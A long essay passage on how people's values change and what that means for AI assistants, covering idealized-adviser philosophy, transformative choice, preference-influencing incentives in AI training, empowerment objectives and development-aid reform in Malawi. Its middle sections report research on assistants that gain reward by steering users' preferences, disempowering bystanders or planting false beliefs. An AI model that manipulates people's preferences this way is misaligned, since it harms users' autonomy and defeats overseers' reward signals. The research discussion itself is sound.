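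Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that no hypothetical self can make that choice for them. A friend of his was upset to think that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. Carlsmith still likes to consult imaginary versions of himself, and he most trusts those that are only modestly improved, such as a ghost that can visit any time or place but isn't much cleverer than he is.

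He admits that he has no worked-out account of how someone can choose without any standard and yet not choose arbitrarily, which is a real gap. An opponent can also object that a good enough AI would predict the creative choice too. But the AI would have to predict what she would choose after the hall, after the church and after every other route, and even if it predicted all of these perfectly, it still wouldn't know which route to count. If it picks one and acts on it, it has made part of her choice for her.

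### Can one adviser compare every life?

Some philosophers doubt that a fully informed adviser is possible. According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati begins by supposing that one could exist and asks why anyone should listen to it. The adviser must sympathize with people to know how much it hurts them when a friend lists their faults. A blunt person without that sympathy may not care what such an adviser thinks, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

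Rosati then denies that there could be such an adviser. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means choosing which tastes to have. Ordinary people have to be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

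Sobel illustrates the same difficulty with first kisses. A person who had sampled all her possible first kisses could no longer experience one as someone never kissed before. He considered whether an adviser could avoid this by forgetting. In this model, as described in an online article co-written by crazy88, the adviser lives one life, has its memory wiped, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a quiet life after a thousand others may be nothing like living it. The process might drive the adviser mad. Or the adviser might look down on the ordinary person it advises, as people might look on themselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Advisers built from the same person at twenty and at sixty might also disagree.

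crazy88 and a co-author answer with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of one person, starting at different ages and following different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version has to live more than one life, and the votes combine their conflicting advice. That avoids all of these problems except the last verdict, that she would be better off dead. The article's authors also point out that CEV needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for people, whereas the philosophers were trying to define it.

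A parliament does seem better than one impossible adviser, but someone has to decide how to allocate the seats. If sixty of a hundred simulated versions of a woman learned to read at the church and forty at the hall, the church's values may win the vote, but they could lose if the designer had sampled the classes differently. The parliament gives an answer even when nothing about the woman herself determines one.

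Norlin offers a more modest solution. He thinks Rosati raises hard problems for the ideal adviser but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to theories that require knowing everything about one's options. She might accept a theory about what a person would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. That standard gives up galaxy Joe's advice, which nobody could have followed, and is much closer to what the assistant does when it reads out the housing office's letter.

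### Choosing what cannot be known in advance

L. A. Paul, whose durian example showed how experience can teach what descriptions can't, applies the point to having children. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she considers a couple who decide by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. Under decision theory, they should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Paul argues that they can't do this, because nobody knows what having her own child is like until she has one. She concludes that neither choosing to have a child nor choosing not to is rational on this basis.

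Rules for deciding under ignorance don't help people choose rationally whether to have a child. A cautious person can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad even without knowing the probabilities, but she still needs to know how bad the outcomes are. According to Paul, babysitting isn't similar enough to having a child to give her that knowledge, and a lucky guess doesn't make the decision rational.

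This seems too strong. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) replies that people can estimate the value of such experiences because similar past experiences give them partial knowledge. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. For example, someone who has nursed a sick parent through several winters knows something about broken sleep and about loving a person who needs her constantly.

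These replies help less when the experience also changes what the person wants. Paul grants in a footnote that a scientist with complete knowledge might be able to predict which beliefs and desires a new experience would cause. A very capable AI might then correctly tell a woman that she would be glad of whichever life she chose, just as Sunstein's Mary would have been glad of either health plan. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out that using preferences to break such a tie is a problem because somebody must first decide which preference to use.

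### Learning to love music

People sometimes set out to acquire values they don't yet have. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, calls this aspiration. Katsafanas (2019), in his *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains it with two students in a music class. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he ever enjoys a symphony. Jane wants to love music for its own sake but doesn't yet. She can't say exactly what she hopes to get out of the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through the slow movement. Still, she would turn down a trick that got her the grade without teaching her anything about music.

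Callard says that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that looks ahead to a value she can only partly see. Part of that reason appeals to her as she is now, such as the chocolate or the grade, and part belongs to the person she is trying to become. At first she only half understands her reasons for listening to the music, but she gradually comes to understand them by listening.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already hold. She gave up vegetarianism after visits to relatives in Hungary, because refusing their food conflicted with her idea of a good guest. She knew from the start what she would gain. She knew much less about what she would gain from a doctorate in classics when she began it, and would have said only that she wanted a fulfilling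 life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome and speak Latin there. During the doctorate she came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and responsible for passing the texts on.

Like the woman who has never read anything, an aspirant can't check a forecast of what she will come to value, but she doesn't need to commit herself fully in one decision. Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration* that, for Callard, the dramatic moment of choice is only one step in a longer process. This partly answers Paul, since Jane can study music for a term and see what she thinks of it, although nobody can try out having a child in the same way.

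Katsafanas doubts that any of this needs a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. As he got fitter, running hurt less and he noticed new pleasures in it, until he loved it for itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage. He may well be right, but his example still supports the view that what people end up wanting depends on how they get there, because he came to love running by running. He also observes that Callard's aspirants can all follow people who already appreciate what they are trying to appreciate. Where such people exist, an AI can base a forecast on them.

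### Could an AI deliver the finished state?

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that in three years Jane will love Beethoven's late quartets, and buys her a season ticket now. She will be bored. Her later self would want the ticket, but its value depends on an ear for the music that she hasn't developed yet. Most attempts to give people early what they would eventually want would fail for the same ordinary reason, just as a shelf of novels would do little for a woman who can't read.

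A machine that could change Jane's brain overnight is a harder case. Callard, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, holds that to value something is to believe it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving reasons to act, and feel that these responses are warranted. A powerful enough machine could presumably produce all four. It would then be odd to say that Jane didn't really value music. Most people never worked to love their home town or mother tongue, and people don't usually call those attachments fake.

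But she would lose some or all of her own part in the change. On Callard's account, a change is a person's own work when she makes it because she sees a reason to change. If the machine acted without asking, Jane's love of music would just have happened to her. If she had asked for it, it would be partly hers, but she would have lost the chance to find out on the way that she wanted something different. Callard herself became a philosopher after a career in classics that she calls "brief and doomed". If a machine had granted her wish at the start, she would have become a contented classicist instead.

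### When different routes lead to the same place

None of this proves that different routes usually lead people to different values. Carlsmith allows that, if they avoid obvious mistakes, people might end up with much the same values whatever order they read things and had experiences in. There is little direct evidence either way, because we can't observe the same person taking two different routes.

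Full convergence may not be necessary. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any plausible idealized version of him would devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagree about nearly everything else. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's objections, compares the problem to baldness. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, yet some people are plainly bald. Similarly, some lives may be clearly better for a person than others, while many pairs of lives have no ranking.

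Some people go further and argue that it is safe to assume convergence. If reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions, people who refuse to follow it lose out, and if it doesn't, they lose nothing by following it. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this holds only for people who don't yet know what they care about. A woman who has spent thirty years caring for her disabled brother, and is sure that she should, could lose a great deal by deferring to a procedure that might as easily have produced a different answer.

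Different paths most plausibly lead to the same wants when it comes to health, safety and freedom from hunger. Whether she learned at the church class, the tenants' hall or on the phone app, the woman would still want a warm flat, enough to eat and no eviction, because she needs these for almost any life she might come to want. An AI could be fairly sure of this without knowing which class she would take. But the agreement covers only general aims. A climber and a nervous accountant both want to stay alive but accept very different risks, and a Jehovah's Witness who wants to recover may still refuse a blood transfusion. So the agreement is a good reason to make food and treatment available, but a weaker reason to decide for her how much else she should give up for them.

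In vocation, faith and culture, what people end up wanting seems to depend more on how they get there. A boy apprenticed to a carpenter learns to enjoy a well-cut joint, but in a kitchen he would have learned to enjoy a good sauce. Someone who lives among believers for ten years may come to see her old doubts as shallow, while ten years among sceptics might have made faith look childish to her. More information doesn't obviously settle such differences, because much of what people know about a faith or a craft comes from practising it. People will still agree on some things, since few routes lead anyone to want work that cripples them, but that agreement leaves most of the question open. Even Yudkowsky would have an AI wait for people to decide these matters.

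This is awkward for teachers as well, since whoever picks the woman's class may be picking much of what she will later want. An assistant that knew what earlier students went on to do could at least tell her that people from the hall often became organisers and people from the church often joined the choir. She could then pick a class partly by the people she would like to be around.

An assistant could also use forecasts to check whether there is an end-state to serve, by predicting what she would want after several quite different routes. If the predictions agreed, it would have better grounds for recommending something, and if they didn't, it would have reason to leave the matter with her. The routes would have to be independent, however. If the same assistant had taught everyone in its records, they might want the same things because of its teaching.

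## Can a system predict preferences without changing them?

An assistant that has taught thousands of people to read may predict very well what the next learner will come to want, partly because it will be teaching her too. Making the prediction doesn't change her, but acting on it may. If developers train the assistant on how satisfied people are afterwards, it can score well by making people easier to satisfy.

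Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries because that works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, which would have horrified her when she made the first request.

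### A model of changing preferences

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system takes actions, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
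- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person will next be in states s′ and θ′, given their present states and the system's action
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value of that step to someone in cognitive state θ

T covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change the person who judges it. This does no harm if every person she could become would judge the same plan best. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which of those possible people's judgment counts.

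In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theory videos. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If the system adds up his scores, the total is positive from the third video on. The scores could be the same for reading lessons that a reluctant learner hates at first and then loves, yet many people would approve of those. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which influence is acceptable.

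### Two periods and three ways to keep score

Suppose a system serves someone for two periods, and she starts out wanting A. Serving A is worth 5 to a person who wants A, serving B is worth 12 to a person who wants B, and serving what the person doesn't want is worth nothing. Between the periods, the system can make her want B instead. Developers could score the result by her initial preferences, her preferences in each period, or her final preferences.

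| What the system does | Initial preferences | Preferences in each period | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves A twice and leaves her alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Serves A, steers her, serves B | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Serves B, steers her, serves B | 0 | 12 | 24 |

Without steering, the system can score at most 10 under any rule. If it serves A, steers her and then serves B, she gets 5 and later 12, for a total of 17 when each period is scored separately. Under her final preferences, the A she once enjoyed is worth nothing, but the remaining 12 is still more than the system could score without steering. The system scores highest under final preferences by giving her B from the start, when she doesn't want it, and relying on her later approval.

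Scoring by initial preferences gives the system no reason to steer her. But suppose she takes a class between the periods, on her own initiative, and comes to want B. Under her initial preferences, serving A again still scores 10 and switching to B scores only 5, so the system would keep serving A despite what she had learned.

In other cases, a system can score better by influencing people even when it is judged by their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

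Carroll and colleagues think current training methods resemble the two rules that reward a system for steering people's preferences. Training a recommender system on clicks scores it by what people like at each moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an answer after reading it, which is closer to scoring the system by their final preferences.

Developers can reduce some of these incentives by making the system plan less far ahead. Suppose steering the woman from A to B upset her enough to cause a loss of 30. Serving her would then be worth 12 a period instead of 5, and the extra 7 would make up for the loss after five periods. A system that planned only two periods ahead would not steer her. But short planning can also encourage bad influence. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead takes that later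 loss into account.

### Five more rules

Carroll and colleagues compare five other rules and find that each either permits influence people may not want or leaves the system little to do.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| What she would have wanted in each period if the system had done nothing | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
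| What she wants in each period, but only among plans that leave her preferences on their natural path | Doing nothing is often the only plan left |
| What she wants right now, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One privileged set of preferences, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition | Somebody must choose the set, and serving it can still push her away from it |
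| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as inaction | Doing nothing may again be the only plan left |

The paper's last rule, ParetoUD, also requires that no other qualifying plan be better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the others. It is the most attractive of the five because it allows influence that everyone she could become would accept, which might include that of a good reading teacher.

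However, ParetoUD protects a person least when she has few alternatives to the system. If she could get A for herself in both periods, inaction would score 10 by her initial preferences and steering at most 5 in the plans above, so ParetoUD would rule out steering. If she would otherwise get nothing, inaction scores zero by both sets of preferences, and every plan in the worked example qualifies. The system could then serve B twice and steer her in between.

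### A limit on influence, and who sets the starting point

Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and try to limit it. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, sorts preferences into layers of momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and broad values. These layers can conflict, as when someone works longer hours to support her family until the hours start to harm the family. A system should avoid making such conflicts worse, and it should not add to factual errors that shape what people want. When it is unsure what a person wants, it should keep her options open.

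Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse, looking back, what the system did. On its own this has the same weakness as scoring by final preferences, since the woman who now wants B may be glad that the system steered her. Their separate limit on influence therefore has to do much of the work. It compares her preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

gap at time t = d(average θ at t under π, average θ at t under π₀)

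Here d measures distance. The gap must never exceed one limit, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay below another. Suppose the woman with the letters would have stayed at 0.5 on the earlier 0 to 1 scale of how much she cares about standing up to her landlord, but she spends a year at 0.6 because of the assistant. The monthly gap is 0.1 and the total is 1.2.

Under the formula, a lasting change uses up more of the allowance every month, although lasting change is usually the point of education. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to push her to 0.1 or to 0.9 would be counted as having no influence. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would fix this second problem.

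Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but leave the choice open. If the baseline is a life in which the woman's son reads her letters, six months of lessons may count as a large influence. If it is lessons from a human teacher at the tenants' hall, an assistant that gave the same lessons with the same effect would count as having no influence, even if the woman became an organiser. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's present path includes discrimination or addiction. If the baseline were Jayamma's life at the brick kiln, for instance, telling her about better-paid work could count against the assistant.

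A company that picked its own baseline could use the previous version of its product. Each new version might then stay within the limit while the small shifts in people's preferences added up over the years. It would be safer for someone else to set several baselines before release and measure against each. The woman should have a say too, and might suggest something like an ordinary evening class as a baseline, though she will be choosing with the values she has beforehand.

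Holding on to someone's old preferences is also a form of influence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls her towards it:

pull = α × (the assistant's estimate − her present values)

If her concern for standing up to the landlord has risen to 0.7 but the assistant still estimates it at 0.5, an α of 0.2 gives a pull of −0.04. Learning from the world may raise her concern again, but an assistant that is slow to update keeps pulling it down. In the simulations, strong alignment to outdated estimates can leave people with values that no longer suit their circumstances. They may not notice, because people in the model keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues assume this pull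 rather than measure it in real users, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but not how common it is.

### Growth or noise?

An assistant that tries to follow a person's changing preferences has to decide which changes to follow. The experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* gives some idea of how difficult that is. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

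On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated choices 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). About 150 people were relatively steady in both their answers and their models, about 150 were unsteady in both, and about 100 were steady in only one.

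When the researchers trained a separate AI model on each person's answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. The individual models also mostly got worse at predicting the unsteady group over time.

The steady participants changed too, relying more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. Their choices fit two explanations. Making the choices may have helped them work out what they thought, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and stopped reading the other facts, in which case it should follow the earlier ones.

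Two weeks of hypothetical choices is too short for much moral growth, so the study provides better evidence about noise than about growth. An assistant could estimate the noise by asking the same question twice in one day, since few people change their values that quickly. It could then treat only larger and longer-lasting changes as possible growth, and ask the person for her reasons. The researchers also want AI to learn from reasons as well as choices.

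### Can obedience use up a person's choices?

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an online essay summarising a longer paper, argues that an AI could understand people's intentions perfectly, follow them faithfully and still reduce their control over the world. People evolved to feel in control when they act on their own intentions. But if an AI helps form those intentions, people may still feel in control after losing it.

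The essay supports this with a simulation. An artificial person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, and the value of each action drifts at random. An AI works out which action is currently best and raises that action's value by about 1/200 of the random fluctuation. After 10,000 steps, the person almost always chooses the same action. Fixing the AI's knowledge of the person's original values makes little difference. The person's total reward rises, so the AI would seem successful if judged only by reward.

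The simulation illustrates the worry more than it tests it, because the designers' rule for the AI largely explains the result. Small pushes towards whatever is already ahead reinforce one another, while random changes partly cancel out. Still, a recommender follows a similar rule if it always moves the current favourite to the top of the list.

The essay's claim that people also lose power as others become able to predict them is too broad. A café owner who knows what a regular customer will order has not taken a choice away from her. She loses power if he raises the price of her coffee or stops stocking everything else because he can predict her order.

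A commenter objected that people want several good options, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve them. The essay's author replied that a system which treats agency as one value among many will trade it away for things that are easier to provide, so agency needs separate protection. This worry is fair, and the simulation gives an example of it. But the essay also proposes that AI systems, rather than people, should judge whether an action reduces human agency. If those systems judged badly, people would have lost one of their main ways of finding out.

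### Helping without knowing the goal

Some researchers protect agency by making it the whole objective. They train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, meaning her influence over future states of the world, without trying to find out what she wants. Klyubin and colleagues introduced a mathematical measure of empowerment in 2005, and Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, adapted it for assistants. Their version measures how much a person's action a, taken in state s, reveals about a later state s⁺:

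I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

Suppose she is equally likely to press either of two buttons. If each opens a different door, pressing one doubles the probability that its door opens, from one half to one, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons open the same door, her empowerment is 0. The assistant adds up these amounts over time, giving less weight to later moments, and tries to make the total large.

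Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, increasing a person's empowerment raises a lower bound on the reward she can expect. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that she could eventually reach any state. The guarantee is therefore an average that includes many goals she doesn't have.

They tested the method on simulated people. In one task, the assistant moved blocks around a grid while a simulated person tried to reach a goal. With two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as an older empowerment method, and with more blocks it did much better. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, a simulated cook in a cramped kitchen scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0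 and 6.0.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried the idea with real programmers. Their assistant writes code only while the next part is predictable, then stops so that the programmer can make the next decision. They cut programs off at random points, had a language model estimate how likely the text after each cut was, and trained the assistant on the longest continuation that stayed above a set probability. With a simulated programmer, this raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 percent over ordinary fine-tuning.

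Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the one trained for empowerment. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long, so people may have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less.

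The study measured what programmers liked and used, not whether they became better programmers. For a beginner, the predictable parts are often the ones to practise. An assistant that handled only the predictable parts of the woman's letters would read out the greeting and the date, which she could learn to read first, and leave her to struggle with the paragraph on tenancy law.

### When more options are not what someone needs

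An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment has no direct reason to make her easier to please, but it may have a reason to make her less settled. In Myers and colleagues' version, empowerment depends on how she actually behaves. If she always does the same thing, observing her action adds no information about the future, so her empowerment at that moment is zero, however many other things she could have done. A woman with a quiet routine would score badly, and an assistant could raise her score by disrupting that routine. Klyubin's original measure avoids this problem because it is based on the most influence a person could have, but it is harder to calculate.

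Some people also want fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, but that an assistant should not discourage people from having one. The gamblers who locked themselves out of their betting accounts gave up an option on purpose. An assistant that protected every option would have to argue with them or let them back in.

Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids and generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The bystander's empowerment was lower in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending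 on the assistant's abilities and objective. In one layout the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, and in another it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user.

The worst result came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander. An assistant with the same powers that maximised the user's empowerment produced the lowest figure, 27 percent, so empowerment was sometimes the safer objective. Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the empowerment of both people. This raised the bystander's influence in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost it and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less. People get in each other's way more on a five-by-five grid than in most homes, but the same problem could arise if an assistant booked every free appointment at a housing advice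 centre in case its user needed one.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure closer to Sen's idea of capability. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C(g), the probability that she would achieve it, with a discount for delay. The estimate takes account of her mistakes. Her power in bits is then:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

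The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that goals she can reliably achieve count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. A person who can achieve any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. Now suppose she chooses from a menu and sometimes picks the wrong item. If she gets what she wants 60 percent of the time from a menu of six, but only 28 percent of the time from a menu of twenty, the shorter menu gives her about 1.1 bits and the longer one about 0.6. An assistant using this measure would offer her the shorter menu.

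The assistant would also sometimes check an instruction before carrying it out. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and the assistant does best by asking her to confirm it once. Such a check would suit the woman who told her phone to discard everything from the housing office. But the measure gives all goals equal weight. Being able to reply to the clinic counts for no more than being able to enter a cereal-box competition, unless the designers leave the competition off the list of goals.

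Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the measure on people, and they name some worrying consequences. The assistant might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate. Kanwal and Tran's rule against adding to factual errors would forbid this. The assistant might also let people depend on it completely, because a goal counts as achievable whether the person can achieve it alone or only with the assistant's help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down. Teaching the woman to read would then increase her power in a way that reading her letters aloud would not.

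## Institutions, latrines and family size: what happened when the result was imposed first

Governments and aid agencies have acted on predictions that citizens would come to want honest public accounts, that villagers would want toilets and that parents would want fewer children. The predictions were plausible because people in richer places already wanted these things. In all three cases, planners pursued the result first and expected the skills, habits and wishes that usually accompany it to develop afterward.

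### Copying what a capable state looks like

Poor countries and their donors have spent decades, and billions of dollars, trying to make ministries, courts and police forces work better. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, try to explain why so little has changed. To show how slow progress has been, they use a scale on which Somalia scores 1 and Singapore scores 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. Even if it started at Somalia's level, it had gained only 1.5 points in that time, or 0.025 points a year, and it had 7.5 points still to go:

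7.5 ÷ 0.025 = 300 years

They average three such indices and get 1,768 years for Haiti. Such figures are poor forecasts, because a country's past pace doesn't determine its future one. Singapore itself became independent only in 1965. But the figures suggest that the usual methods of reform weren't working.

Part of the explanation is isomorphic mimicry, a term Pritchett and colleagues take from the sociology of organisations. A ministry can win money and approval by doing its job well, or by resembling a ministry elsewhere that does. If nobody measures how well it does the job, resemblance is safer. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission paid millions of dollars for a modern courthouse and jail after the violence of the early 2000s. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year and the jail held a handful of inmates, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique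 adopted new financial laws and an advanced information system, and assessors gave it an average of B for changes on paper and C for practice. Ministry officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

The other part is premature load bearing, which means giving a new organisation more work than it can yet do. *Building State Capability* (2017), a later book by the same three writers, compares this to crossing a chasm. Someone can shoot a thread across on an arrow, then use the thread to pull a string, the string to pull a rope and the rope to pull a steel cable. Sending a heavy load across on the string would lose both the load and the string. Similarly, a young tax office that has to enforce high rates and complicated rules will face more bribes and threats than its staff can resist. Once the staff are used to making deals, the office may be less able to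 collect even a simple tax.

Afghanistan's land records are one of the book's examples. A survey that relied heavily on American support began in 1966. By 1977 it had covered 45 percent of landowners and a fifth of the arable land but had produced no title deeds. A later national plan gave the government until the end of 2008 to start registering titles in all urban and rural areas. In 2006 the Afghan government had about $105 per person to spend, including foreign aid. The United States government had five times as much per person in 1902, after adjusting for inflation.

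The best statistical evidence for the theory comes from building permits. Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, compares how long a permit should take by law with how long firms say it took. In Sudan in 2014, following the legal process took 270 days, but half the firms that had received a permit reported getting it within five days. These firms had probably made a deal with an official. Among the least capable governments, those with stricter rules had a larger share of suspiciously quick permits.

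This fits the theory, but a correlation can't show that strict rules wear down a government's ability to enforce them, because politicians who expect to sell exemptions also have a reason to pass strict rules. Pritchett himself notes that leaders often profit from the gap between law and practice.

Pritchett and colleagues accept some copying. They think everyone should get cheap, effective vaccines as soon as possible, because each country doesn't need to reinvent them. Their argument against copying applies to work such as teaching, policing and deciding disputes, which depends on huge numbers of people using their judgment face to face.

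### Malawi's accounts from 1995 to 2020

*Malawi's Cashgate Scandal* (Andrews, 2025) follows one such reform over 25 years. In 1995 Malawi's government began replacing manual bookkeeping with software that tied each payment to the budget. The World Bank supported the project, which was meant to help managers plan spending and to reduce opportunities for theft. A pilot in five ministries had technical faults and too little money and training, and officials in all five rejected the system.

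The World Bank nevertheless financed a full version in 2003. Its *Project appraisal document on a proposed credit* (2003) put the credit for the wider financial management project at $23.7 million. When this version also went badly, Malawian officials visited Tanzania, where reviewers from the International Monetary Fund had praised a system that the entire public sector used. Four months later the government hired Tanzanian consultants to install the same software in Malawi. By 2011 every ministry had it.

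There were plenty of warnings. A 2006 article in a budgeting journal reported that the finance ministry and the Accountant General were neglecting the system. In 2009 a review that Malawi's president had ordered found that the software did not flag suspicious payments, let officials spend from budgets that were already used up, and checked users only by name and password. The government kept installing it. In April 2010 the World Bank's *Malawi* (2010) rated the project's outcomes "moderately satisfactory", though it called the risk to those outcomes substantial and advised simpler designs suited to what a country could absorb.

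In September 2013 gunmen shot Paul Mphwiyo, the finance ministry's budget director, outside his home. He survived, and within days there were reports that officials had been stealing millions of dollars. Donor-funded auditors put the losses between April and December 2013 at $30 million but did not examine earlier years. The European Union, Britain and Norway suspended about $150 million in aid.

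Donors and critics disagreed about how much of this was the software's fault. The German ambassador pointed out that the system had made it possible to trace who took the money. That is a fair defence, and the scandal doesn't show that computers increased theft, since nobody knows how much officials stole under the old manual system. But the new system took many years and millions of dollars, and it failed to prevent the theft it was meant to prevent.

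The government responded by buying different software. In 2016 World Bank evaluators warned that loopholes would probably remain, because officials and politicians had not accepted the reform. The Nation's *World Bank warns of fresh Ifmis loopholes* reported that officials were still making some payments outside the system, where no software could check them. In July 2020 the government was again promising to introduce its new system. *Law Enforcement and High-Level Corruption in Malawi* (2021) still found considerable weaknesses in security and auditing.

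Malawi lacked trained staff, but it lacked acceptance even more. Money could buy Tanzania's software, but not whatever willingness Tanzanian officials had to work within it. The forecast that Malawians would want honest accounts was right, and in December 2013 civil society groups were protesting that the government was investigating too slowly. But those who wanted honest accounts were not the ones who had to keep them, and some of the bookkeepers had good reasons to want the opposite. A forecast of what "the country" will want can be true of most people in it but false of the few whose cooperation the plan needs.

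### Starting with a problem that officials choose

*How (not) to fix problems that matter* (Bridges and Woolcock, 2017) concludes that Malawi's long efforts at reform have had little success, and recommends working on problems that Malawians choose themselves. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock have developed this into a method called problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA). A group of officials picks a problem that matters to them and breaks it down into causes. They try something small, check quickly whether it helped, and then change it or try something else. They also need a senior official who will permit experiments and persuade others to join in. *Building State Capability* compares the process to learning tennis. The best players all hit a forehand in much the same way, but a learner can't simply copy Roger Federer's forehand into their own game.

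This is scaffolding for governments, and it carries the usual risk that outsiders will choose the goal while claiming only to help governments reach it. *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* aims to avoid this by letting local people nominate the problems and encouraging officials to depart from the original design.

Early evidence for the method came mostly from reforms that had already worked. Rao (2014), in *Problem-driven iterative approaches and wider governance reform*, cites analysis suggesting that most successful reforms had followed PDIA's principles, even if nobody used that name. This is weak support, because a collection of successes leaves out reforms that followed the same principles and failed.

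Lawson and Harris (2023), in *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea*, provide a better test. They followed teams of officials from six African countries who joined a PDIA programme in 2018. Each team had six members, a senior sponsor and coaches who were not supposed to direct the reform. Within eight months, the teams from the Central African Republic, Lesotho and Liberia had made progress, but those from Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria had not.

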